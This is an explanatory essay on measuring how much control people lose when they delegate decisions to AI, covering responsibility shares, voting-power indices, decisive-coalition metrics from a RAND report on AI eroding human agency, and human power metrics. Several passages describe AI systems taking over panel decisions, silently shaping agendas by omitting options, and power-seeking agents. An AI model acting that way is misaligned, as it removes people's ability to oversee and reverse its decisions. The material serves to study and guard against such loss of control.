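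The official's 29 percent came from random error. She might have misread the screen in one case out of 20, and the formula would give her the same share as a colleague who had telephoned 5 percent of the applicants and learned something that was not in the software's data. An official who makes random errors can even get a higher share than one who judges carefully. If a third official reads exactly the same files as the software and applies her own judgment consistently, anyone who knows the files can predict her decisions. Because the full definition of Y includes the data that the software took in, her share is zero, even if she overrules the software whenever she thinks it is wrong.

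The formula has the opposite fault when an AI system does exactly what people tell it to do. Suppose that each week the councillors choose which of two wards should come first, picking each ward equally often, and type their choice into the system, which carries it out. Their instruction is part of the software's input, so knowing Y removes all uncertainty about the outcome. The formula therefore gives the councillors a share of 0, although they made every decision and are highly decisive on Barry's account.

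Knowing the councillors' wishes also leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the system's own share is 0 too. The two shares don't sum to 1 because the whole bit is common to both. Douer and Meyer define their measure as the human's unique contribution, and zero is correct for that purpose. But people usually want an assistant to carry out their wishes, and the better it does so, the smaller their unique contribution becomes.

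Unlike the ratio, the leftover bits can usefully be added up across independent decisions. Officials who decided 5,000 evenly balanced applications by themselves would contribute 5,000 bits a year. If they followed the software with 5 percent random reversals, they would contribute about 1,430, and the council could attribute the loss of some 3,570 bits to buying the system. That makes bits more like tons of carbon dioxide than a share is. However, bits don't reflect a decision's importance, so a parking permit and a decision to take a child into care could each count as one bit. If 99 percent of applications succeed, an official who decides alone contributes only 0.08 bits per case, though the refusals may be the cases that matter most.

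### What raises and lowers the human share

Douer and Meyer illustrate their measure with an autonomous weapon that detects objects and classifies them as targets or not, while a person decides whether to fire. They describe the ability of the person and of the machine by detection sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average reading from a target and the average reading from something else. At zero, the observer cannot tell targets from other objects, and at 3 the observer rarely confuses them. A rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is will depend on it more when its sensitivity is higher than hers.

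The human share therefore falls as the machine improves, even though the operator has the final word on every shot. In Douer and Meyer's example, it drops below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the machine is over three times as sensitive. If time pressure is ignored, the share is the same whether the operator must authorise each shot or can only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that rules requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading.

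Differences in priorities between the operator and the machine raise the operator's share. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. If they weigh mistaken attacks against missed targets in the same way, her share is under 10 percent. If the machine's threshold for calling something a target differs from hers by a factor of more than ten, her share rises to between 40 and 50 percent, because she can no longer rely on its advice. A council charged for lost human share would therefore be charged less if it bought software that made more mistakes or pursued different goals from its own.

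### How people behave in the laboratory

These figures assume a rational operator. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the measure to a simple automated system with one type of failure, as a proof of concept. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did in two further experiments.

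In the first experiment, 60 students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items, shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of good items, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed whether an automated classifier had labeled the item good or defective. The task was hard for half the students and easy for the rest. Every student worked with both a weak classifier, which was right 69 percent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 percent of the time. Students scored points for correct answers and lost more for accepting a defective item than for rejecting a good one.

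| Student's own ability | Classifier | Human share for a rational person | Human share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except for weak students with a strong classifier, who took on almost four times the share that the model recommended. They overestimated their own ability, and would have done better to follow the light and ignore the rectangles. Their average thresholds imply that they overrode the classifier in about one case in ten, and that more than half of those overrides would have been wrong. The best use of the classifier would have been to override it in about one case in 60.

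This result is a problem for any unit that treats the human share of decisions as a measure of control. The weak students had 46 percent of the responsibility, but much of that came from making good advice worse. If the council's officials behaved like them, people would keep nearly half of their role in the grant scheme by this measure, but applicants would get worse decisions than either a rational official or the software alone would have made.

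In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version of the task with two strong classifiers. One weighted errors as the students did. The other was set so strongly against passing defective items that it showed red 80 percent of the time, and only about half of the items it flagged were defective. With the first classifier, the students' share was 43 percent against a prediction of 12 percent, much as before. With the overcautious one, it was 85 percent against a prediction of 73 percent. As the model predicted, the students relied less on a capable system that weighted errors differently than they did.

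The students also rated their own contribution, and across the six conditions these ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. This gives some support to the forum post's suggestion to ask people whether they are disempowered. But the ratings depended most on how good the students thought the classifier was, and less on what they had contributed. The students were mostly engineering undergraduates, and they learned after each trial whether they had been right. A grants official may wait months for such feedback, or never get it.

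Douer and Meyer apply their findings to the European rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. They expect organisations to comply by adding a person who bases most decisions on the system's output, which would leave that person with very little causal responsibility. The law might still hold the person accountable, even though the system was responsible for most of the result.

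### From averages to one event

All these shares are averages over many cases, but a per-act price has to apply to a single case. Calculating entropy requires a probability for each possible outcome, and a single past decision shows only the outcome that occurred. The averages also assume that people and systems behave consistently over time. If officials lose their skills over the years, an analyst has to recalculate the share for each period, because a figure from the first month would overstate their later role.

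For single events, Douer and Meyer suggest comparing beliefs. Suppose that the software's information alone would make an official 90 percent sure that an applicant is eligible, and her own reading alone would make her 40 percent sure. If she would have started at 50 percent and the two sources are independent, combining them properly makes her about 86 percent sure. Let D be a standard measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. Her share in forming the belief is

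human share = D(combined belief, belief from the system alone) ÷ [D(combined belief, belief from the system alone) + D(combined belief, her own belief)]

Her combined belief is much closer to the software's than to her own, so her share is small. If the software had added nothing, her combined belief would equal her own and her share would be 1. This method works for a single case, but it requires knowing what she would have believed from each source alone, and the record normally contains only her decision.

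They therefore add a measure of how reasonable the decision was. They subtract the expected value of the best action from that of the chosen action and raise e to the power of the result, so the best choice scores 1 and worse choices score less. The score depends on the unit used for value. A choice that falls £500 short of the best one scores about 0.61 if value is measured in thousands of pounds and practically zero if it is measured in pounds. An official who sensibly followed the software every time would also score 1, since following good advice is reasonable whether or not it leaves her any control.

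Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, start from a different comparison, between the combined system and people working alone. In the arrangement they study, the AI decides when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. They call the choice to deploy it blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely:

blame = the larger of 0 and [P(bad outcome with the AI) − P(bad outcome with people only)]

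They then reduce this figure if the AI makes decisions cheaper. For an individual mistake, they ask whether people working without the AI would have made it too. If not, they blame the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases to people.

This measure applies to an act, the decision to deploy, because it compares outcomes with and without that decision. Suppose there are 5,000 grant applications, and officials alone wrongly refuse 4 percent of them while the combined system wrongly refuses 6 percent. The council is then to blame for about 100 extra wrongful refusals, before any reduction in blame for lower costs. But if the combined system wrongly refuses only 3 percent, the blame is zero, even if the system passes no cases to officials and residents have no way to change its rules.

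## Can voting-power indices measure the influence of people and machines?

When an official reads a software recommendation and then decides, no rule specifies how much of the decision belongs to the software. A voting committee is easier to analyse because its rules determine how individual choices combine into an outcome. Since the 1940s, researchers have used such rules to calculate voting-power indices, which measure how often a voter is decisive, meaning that their choice settles the outcome given what the others do.

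Suppose a council has a panel of five people to settle disputed grant applications. Each member has one vote, and an application needs three votes to succeed. The council then replaces two members with an AI system that casts both their votes. The AI now holds 40 percent of the votes, but not necessarily 40 percent of the power.

### How often a vote decides

Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, credit Lionel Penrose with the first scientific study of voting power, published in 1946. Penrose's measure treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. A voter's power is the proportion of combinations in which that voter is decisive. The three people left on the panel can vote in eight ways, and the AI's two votes are decisive in six of them.

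| People voting yes | Ways this can happen | Do the AI's two votes decide? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No, the application fails either way |
| 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | No, the application succeeds either way |

The AI therefore settles every case on which the three people disagree. Each person is decisive only when the other yes votes come to exactly two, which happens when the AI votes one way and both colleagues vote the other. That is two of the eight ways the others can vote. Penrose's measure is 0.75 for the AI and 0.25 for each person.

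The American jurist John Banzhaf, who did not know of Penrose's work, had the same idea in 1965. He only wanted to compare voters with one another, so his index gives each voter's share of the total. The total here is 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the AI has 50 percent of the Banzhaf index with 40 percent of the votes.

Penrose's measure also separates power from luck. If r is the chance that a voter ends up on the winning side, the voter's power is

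ψ = 2r − 1

A voter whose vote never matters still wins half the time, so r is 0.5 and ψ is zero. Each person on the panel wins 62.5 percent of the time, and the AI wins 87.5 percent of the time. Brian Barry, who distinguished luck from decisiveness, reinvented this measure in 1980.

Voting weights alone can be a very poor measure of influence. In the first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor. They never could, because each had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could not affect any outcome between 1958 and 1972.

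The main alternative to Banzhaf's index is the one that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible voting orders in which that voter brings the total up to the number needed. The AI does this when it votes second or third of the four, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so its index is one half. Each person's is one sixth. Banzhaf's index gives the same shares here, but the two can differ. If approval needed the votes of one particular member and at least one of two others, the required member would have 60 percent of the Banzhaf index and 67 percent of the Shapley–Shubik index.

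Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Penrose and Shapley–Shubik indices rest on different ideas of power. Penrose measured influence over whether a proposal passes. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from bargaining theory and estimates the share of a fixed prize each voter can expect when the winners divide it. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that this second idea is coherent. In a three-person body, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each voter 1/3 whether decisions need a majority or unanimity, while Penrose's measure gives each voter 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity. Penrose's measure suits lost control better, because residents care what the panel decides and the panel has no prize to divide.

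Voting-power indices also give the value of a vote in money. Someone who will gain £1 million if the panel approves an application and lose £1 million if it refuses, and who knows nothing about the members' opinions, should pay up to £250,000 for one member's vote, or £750,000 for the AI's two. The price is the index times half of the £2 million stake, because the vote would have gone the buyer's way half the time anyway. A charge on delegation would multiply the stake by the chance of deciding the outcome, and Penrose's measure could supply that chance.

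But unlike tons, the powers of individual members don't add up to the power of the group. Under the 1958 rules, France and Germany had a power of 0.3125 each and Belgium had 0.1875, which sum to 0.8125. If the three had always voted together, their joint power would have been 0.75. On the original panel of five people, each member is decisive with probability 3/8, so the powers of three members sum to 9/8, which is too large to be a probability. Three members who always voted together would have a power of exactly 1.

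### Coin tosses and real elections

The assumption that everyone votes at random has large consequences in a national electorate. With n voters, the chance that one vote is decisive is about

√(2/π) ÷ √n ≈ 0.8 ÷ √n

In Penrose's model, each of a million voters has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the outcome. With a hundred times as many voters, each vote would be only ten times less likely to be decisive, so the voters' total power would be ten times as great. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million people should have only ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million.

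Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this square-root law's assumption that elections are much closer in large places than in small ones. If voters tossed coins, a million of them would almost always split nearly in half. Real electorates lean one way or the other, and how far they lean depends little on their size. If a forecast gives one party 52 percent of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points, the chance of a decisive vote is the probability density at 50 percent, about 10.6, divided by the number of voters, n.

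| Number of voters | Chance of a decisive vote if everyone tosses a coin | Chance with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 940 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 94,000 |

Gelman and colleagues modelled the winning margin as proportional to n^α, where n is the number of voters. The exponent α would be −0.5 if people voted by tossing coins, and 0 if the margin didn't depend on n. Across states in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was −0.16. Elections to state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments also gave values closer to 0 than to −0.5. Overall, the chance of a decisive vote fell roughly as 1/n^0.9, much nearer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

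They attribute this to swings in opinion that move many voters at once. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its result was no easier to forecast. To check the explanation, they took presidential votes by congressional district, removed each year's national swing and assigned the districts at random to imaginary states. The best-fitting α for these shuffled elections was −0.494, almost exactly the value that coin tossing predicts. The square-root law therefore fails because voters respond to the same events. If many voters took advice from the same AI model, that advice would be another common cause of swings in opinion.

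### What the rules grant

Felsenthal and Machover would accept that real voters don't toss coins. They call Penrose's measure *a priori*, meaning that it describes the power a voter has by virtue of the rule alone. In 1995 the four largest members of the European Union each had ten votes in the Council of Ministers. This gave them equal formal power but not equal influence, because some had better diplomats or cared more about particular issues. Equality before the law, similarly, doesn't make people equally successful. On this view, an index describes a constitution, so it shouldn't change whenever opinions do.

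Coleman (1968) similarly wrote in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* that analysing the power given by the rules can't predict behaviour but is a useful input to predictions. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that all outcomes should have equal weight because every voter has the right to choose either way. Gelman and colleagues reply that counting all voters equally is different from counting all combinations of votes equally, because a model can treat every voter alike and still let neighbours tend to vote the same way. They don't object to rules that ignore passing political preferences, but think any such rule should fit how people vote on average.

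*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment that gives the indices some support. It measured how much power blocks of votes gave people in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected this power, while other indices and the simple proportion of votes did not. The experimenters chose their subjects and chat rooms to remove outside political forces and leave mainly vote trading. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the election data, because it excludes the shared swings found in real elections. Felsenthal and Machover also mention a study by Leech of large companies with a few big shareholders and many small ones, in which the Banzhaf index matched expert judgments of power better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

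The two approaches give different figures for the council's panel, where the AI decides whenever the three people disagree. If each person's vote is treated as a coin toss, the AI decides three cases in four. If the three people in fact agreed on nine applications out of ten, it would decide one in ten. The first figure is more useful when the council writes the panel's rules, because nobody yet knows what cases will come up. A charge for control that people have actually lost would have to use the second figure, which requires records of how members vote.

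Coleman also defined a measure for a body as a whole, the power of a collectivity to act, which is the proportion of vote combinations in which a proposal passes. The original United Nations Security Council needed seven votes out of 11, including all five permanent members, so it could act in about 2.8 percent of combinations. When it later grew to 15 members and required nine votes, the figure fell to about 2.6 percent.

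A similar calculation shows the effect of giving an AI system a veto. Three people who decide by majority can act in half of all combinations of votes. If an AI system must also approve, they can act in a quarter, and each person's power falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The system can block any of their decisions but cannot act without them. Penrose's measure combines the power to block action with the power to initiate it, which Coleman separated in a later paper. The distinction matters for reversal because a veto over new proposals might include a veto over removing the system.

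### Votes that nobody needed

Arash Abizadeh, a political scientist at McGill University, thinks the older measures contain a more basic mistake. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, he argues that a voter can help cause an outcome without being decisive. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither assassin was decisive, but both helped cause the death. The same is true of the six councillors who outvoted a seventh to buy the grant system.

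The alternative counts partial effects. *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2024) motivates it with a random walk. For a given combination of votes, a voter on the losing side scores 0 and a decisive voter scores 1. For anyone else on the winning side, the random walk has supporters of the outcome change sides one at a time, in random order, for as long as the outcome stays the same. The voter's score is the chance that they become decisive before changing sides. A voter's power is their average score over all combinations of votes.

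When six of the seven councillors vote yes and four votes are needed, each of the six has a score of 5/6 × 4/5, or 2/3. Their scores sum to 4, the number of votes the motion needed. The measure therefore avoids the odd result that the council decided something while every member had zero control. That makes it more promising than Penrose's measure for harms that many people cause together.

The choice of measure also changes the apparent power of the AI on the panel. By the recursive measure, the AI has about 0.84 and each person about 0.44, so the AI's share of the total is 39 percent instead of 50 percent, though both calculations use the same votes and rules. An auditor would have to choose a measure on philosophical grounds before saying whether the AI has more power than its share of votes.

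Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) also tested the measures against five conditions that concern voters with a veto. Penrose's measure failed four of them, the Shapley–Shubik index failed two and the recursive measure met them all. They designed the recursive measure and chose the conditions, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. But Penrose's measure does have a problem with vetoes. If ten people must all agree, any one can block any proposal, yet the measure gives each a power of only 1/512.

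Abizadeh also thinks that members of a permanent minority, such as French speakers in Canada, have less power than others even if every vote has the same formal weight. An index based only on rules would not measure this difference. If a few AI systems began to vote alike on many boards, the people on those boards could also become a permanent minority.

### When three members ask the same model

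An AI system can decide what a panel does without having a vote. Suppose that three members of the original five-person panel always follow the advice of the same AI model. The model then decides every application, and the other two members are never decisive, because the three always vote together and three votes are enough. The voting rules have not changed, so Penrose's measure is still 3/8 for each of the five people and zero for the model.

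The model's advice can dominate the panel's decisions even if members don't always follow it. Suppose all five members consult the model, and each follows it 80 percent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. Each member then votes against the advice in 10 percent of cases, but the panel departs from it only when at least three members vote against it in the same case, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. A review of each member's override rate would therefore overstate how often the panel departs from the advice.

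In a large electorate, a model's measured influence depends on how everyone else is assumed to vote. Consider a referendum with a million voters, of whom 20,000 always follow one model's recommendation. If the others tossed coins, their votes for the two sides would nearly always be within about 2,000 of each other, and the model would decide practically every referendum. If the others instead had an expected split of 50–50 with a standard error of 3 points, the model would decide about a quarter of referendums. The random-voting assumption can therefore exaggerate a model's influence, just as it exaggerates a single voter's.

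Measuring this influence requires data on who uses which model and how closely they follow its advice. The model's provider may know who its users are but not how they vote, and the returning officer sees the result without knowing what advice people took. Agreement between voters and a model would not be enough to show influence, since people might have voted the same way without it. Researchers could randomly vary the advice and see whether votes change, which might be acceptable on a practice panel but hardly in a real election.

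The influence may also ultimately belong to people. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat AI systems as rules that turn people's preferences into outcomes, and ask how well the systems respond to those preferences. They want the people a system affects to help decide whether to use it, what data to train it on and what it should aim for. Some of the power that a calculation attributes to an AI adviser would really belong to whoever chose the priorities it applies, whether residents or the supplier.

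### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) applies this kind of mathematics directly to the loss of human control. The report, published in April by the US research organisation RAND, draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It describes a decision process by its decisive coalitions, groups that can fix the collective choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive.

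Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. They think these metrics can be applied to many kinds of decision processes and can reveal when the loss of human agency speeds up. The council's panel is an example of how the metrics might behave if its five members were replaced one after another by the same AI system, which casts all the votes it takes over in the same way.

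| Members replaced | Penrose's measure for each remaining person | Penrose's measure for the AI | Minimal decisive coalitions | Smallest coalition | Coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | none | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first replacement does not change the power of the remaining people or the number and size of the minimal coalitions. Only the last column shows a loss, as the number of groups of people who could decide by themselves falls from ten to four. The membership of coalitions therefore gives an earlier warning than their number or size, or the power of the remaining people.

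Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power themselves, as on the panel. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Voting-power indices can make disenfranchisement look like progress if a government tracks only the people who still have a vote. If the council cut its panel from five people to three, with no AI member, each remaining person's power would rise from 3/8 to 1/2. The two people removed would lose all of theirs, and the total would fall from 1.875 to 1.5. Felsenthal and Machover give a similar warning about shares of power. Ireland's share of the Banzhaf index rose when Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, but its absolute power fell, though by less than that of most other members.

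In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the table, this happens at the third replacement, when the AI can decide everything alone. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) discusses a related theorem from social choice theory, by Maniquet and Mongin, about groups that sort items into categories. The theorem assumes that the group's decision about an item depends only on how members classify that item, and that the group follows any unanimous view. Under these and the theorem's other conditions, wherever two decisive coalitions overlap, the overlap is decisive too. In a finite group, the overlaps can shrink until one person remains, who is a dictator. Under majority voting on the panel, an overlap need not be decisive. Members 1, 2 and 3 are decisive, and so are members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3 alone is not.

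A single minimal coalition isn't always a sign of lost control, though. If the panel required all five people to agree, it would have one minimal coalition, the whole panel, and every member would have a veto. The count of minimal coalitions therefore needs to be read together with their membership, which is perhaps why Moon and Boudreaux propose both.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from the end state: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing the systems would be costly and complex. Only the first follows from the coalitions. A town whose grants panel reached the end state could leave it the next month if the town still had trained people and the power to change the panel's rules.

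Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop tests for whether AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape the options. They say policymakers should consider a minimum human presence in those coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations and governments track the coalitions' membership over time, and that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux told RAND that the team is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

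The minimum for human presence is the easiest of these to put into law, and also the easiest to satisfy without changing much. A board could meet it with people who all follow the same model's advice. Boudreaux's list of trends to watch would help, because it includes how often people override AI recommendations and how long they have to decide. Those figures describe behaviour, so they could reveal a loss of control that the list of coalition members would not show.

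### Who orders the votes

Whoever controls the agenda can decide the outcome even when every vote is free and independent. Suppose three councillors, Ann, Ben and Cara, must choose whether to fund roofs, boilers or insulation first. They rank the options as follows.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Roofs | Boilers | Insulation |
| Ben | Boilers | Insulation | Roofs |
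| Cara | Insulation | Roofs | Boilers |

Roofs beat boilers by two votes to one, boilers beat insulation, and insulation beats roofs. Majority preferences form a cycle, so no option beats both of the others. The council normally votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers against insulation | Boilers | Boilers against roofs | Roofs |
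| Roofs against insulation | Insulation | Insulation against boilers | Boilers |
| Roofs against boilers | Roofs | Roofs against insulation | Insulation |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If an AI system drafts the council's agendas, it could produce any of the three results, though each councillor's index stays at 1/2 and the system has no vote. The councillors could respond by voting strategically. In the first row, they would see that choosing boilers leads to roofs, so Ben and Cara would vote for insulation at the first stage, and it would win. But each of the three orders still leads to a different winner, so a system that accounted for strategic voting could still choose the result.

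The order of votes matters only when preferences form a circle. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these, or one in 18, form a circle. In the other 204, one option beats both of the others and wins whatever the order. If all rankings were equally likely, control of the order alone would therefore be a fairly limited power.

Leaving options out is much stronger. In each of those 204 cases, someone who can remove one option before the vote can remove the one that would have won. The councillors then choose freely between the other two, and nothing in the minutes looks unusual. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people may never learn what was removed. Several councils already have staff who prepare shortlists, but a councillor can ask them what was on the long list. An AI system that generates the options itself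 may never have produced a long list.

One could build an index of agenda-setting power by applying Penrose's approach to rankings instead of votes. An agenda-setter who may drop any option would score close to 1, and one who only orders the votes would score about 0.06. The calculation needs a complete list of the options. Such a list exists for a choice among three kinds of home repair, but not for a question such as how a town should spend its money over ten years, where most of the work is thinking of the options.

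### What one act changes

Setting a per-act price requires knowing the effect of a single delegation, but many delegations have no effect on any voting-power index. Buying an AI adviser for a panel member or letting software draft the agenda does not change the voting rule. Even changing the number of votes a member has may have no effect. Under the Council of Ministers' 1981 rules, Luxembourg had two votes and Denmark and Ireland had three each, but all three had the same power.

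Identical acts can change a voting-power index by different amounts. On the panel of five, the first replacement leaves each remaining member's power at 3/8, the second cuts it to 1/4 and the third cuts it to 0. The AI's power rises more evenly, from 0 to 3/8, 3/4 and 1. After the first and second replacements, the remaining people can still get their way if they all agree, but after the third they can't. A measure based on that ability would attribute the whole loss to the third replacement, although the three were alike and the first two made the loss possible.

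The mathematics behind the Shapley–Shubik index can be used to divide such a loss. The method averages each replacement's effect over every order in which the three could happen. Each comes last, triggering the loss, in two of the six orders, so each is assigned a third of it. The same method would assign half the loss to each of the two towns that each dismissed the officials who could have run the grant scheme. The rule is fair where acts are alike and nobody can say which one mattered.

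To divide a loss among acts with a voting-power index, someone needs a complete list of the acts and the effect of every combination of them, and 20 acts have more than a million combinations. The shares also change as the list grows. If the council replaced a fourth member, the people would lose nothing further, but the loss would be split four ways, so the share assigned to each of the first three replacements would fall from a third to a quarter.

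## Can we measure what people are still able to bring about?

Delegating a decision can reduce what people are able to do even if every voting-power index stays the same. A human power metric is meant to detect that loss. It measures how well people could achieve a wide range of possible goals from their current situation, which quantifies Barry's idea of power.

### An average over possible goals

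The version of this idea that later work builds on was designed for machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and to answer that they needed a definition of power. They chose the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, gives the agent a score in each possible state of the world. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a value to each state. For each goal, let V*(s) be the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, where a factor γ below 1 discounts each later step. Then

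POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over all goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the factor in front turns a total into an amount per step. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can choose which of two states to stay in, it has 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With four states, it has 4/5.

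An act hardly changes the POWER score if people can undo it at once, but an irreversible act can change it a great deal. Turner and colleagues prove that if people can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the states' scores differ by at most 1 − γ times the range of rewards. When γ is 0.99 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the difference is at most 0.01.

The score also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to sit in a dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues accept this, and their main theorems concern what holds for most collections of goals.

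### Four priorities and one contract

Suppose the councillors might want the grant scheme to put any one of four groups first: the poorest households, the homes in worst repair, people over 80, or families with babies. Their officials could carry out each priority with probability 0.9. The new software would manage the first three with probability 0.99, but it has no data on babies, so it can't carry out the fourth. Under a second version of the contract, the council can withdraw. If it did, its officials, somewhat out of practice, would be able to put families with babies first with probability 0.8.

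| | Poorest | Worst repair | Over 80 | Babies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Software, no withdrawal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Software, right of withdrawal | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The last column is a simple form of POWER, with four equally likely goals that people either attain or don't. The council enters in its accounts the average without the act minus the average with it. For the first contract, this is 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16, a loss of control. For the second, it is 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04, a small gain. The software and the 5,000 applications are the same in both cases, so the whole gap of 0.20 comes from one clause. If withdrawal under that clause restored the fourth priority with a probability below 0.63, the second contract would also count as a loss.

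### From one goal to one person

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have designed a metric specifically for human power. They published the first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and the second in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They want AI systems to pursue human power as an objective, and they don't discuss charges. But a system with that objective has to calculate how each of its acts changes people's power, which is the calculation the council needs.

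Both papers treat a goal as a set of states that somebody might want, such as all those in which the roof is mended. The AI system doesn't try to work out what anyone's actual goals are, because goals change and behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably. For each person and each goal, the 2026 metric starts with a capability C:

C = 1 if the goal is attained now, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C at the next step

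C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, marked down for delay. With γ at 0.95 a year, a roof that will certainly be mended in two years scores about 0.90. The agent in Turner and colleagues' definition always acts perfectly, whereas Heitzig and Potham's person makes mistakes, follows habits and has to guess what others will do. A person's power I is then

I = log₂ (the sum over all goals of C^ζ)

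The unit is the bit. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit, and someone who can bring about any of four has 2. The measure raises the probability of achieving each outcome to an exponent ζ (zeta), which has to exceed 1 so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, can get any one result with probability 1/2, which squared is 1/4. That person has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, the same as someone with no choice in a predictable world.

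With ζ at 2, the councillors have 1.70 bits while their officials decide. The first contract lowers this by 0.14 bits, to 1.56, and the second raises it by the same amount, to 1.84. Squaring gives the improved priorities more weight than they have in the average, and withdrawal would now need to work with a probability of only 0.55 for the second contract to break even.

The 2026 paper derives this formula from axioms. Under one, adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing. Under another, the ranking of situations stays the same if every goal becomes equally harder to attain. Under a third, which leads to the logarithm, the power in each area of someone's life adds up when those areas don't affect each other. The simple form of C does not follow from axioms, and Heitzig and Potham call it a pragmatic choice.

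### Limits on trading one person's power for another's

A town has many residents, so the metric has to combine their individual power into a present total, P:

P = −log₂ (the sum over all people of 2^(−ξ I))

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total protects the people with least power. The formula is derived from several conditions, including that names don't matter and that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Two more conditions concern how power is distributed, and either one is enough to complete the derivation.

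- Inequality aversion: moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as they don't change places.
- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain, however large, to another who began with equal power.

Suppose ξ is 1 and two residents can each choose between two outcomes, so each has 1 bit. P is then −log₂(1/2 + 1/2), or 0. An act that leaves the first resident with no choice and gives the second 1,024 options lowers P to about −0.001. The act counts as a slight loss, and still would if the second resident got a billion options.

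A person's last bit is protected only against gains to a limited number of others. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people, each starting with 1 bit, can make up for the loss of that bit. With ξ at 1, this protects against gains to one other person, but the loss would be outweighed if two others each went from two options to more than four. Protecting a resident's last choice against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that such aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. The trade-offs are milder for people with many options. With ξ at 1, taking one option from someone who has n can be offset by giving two to another person with n, or five to a person with 2n.

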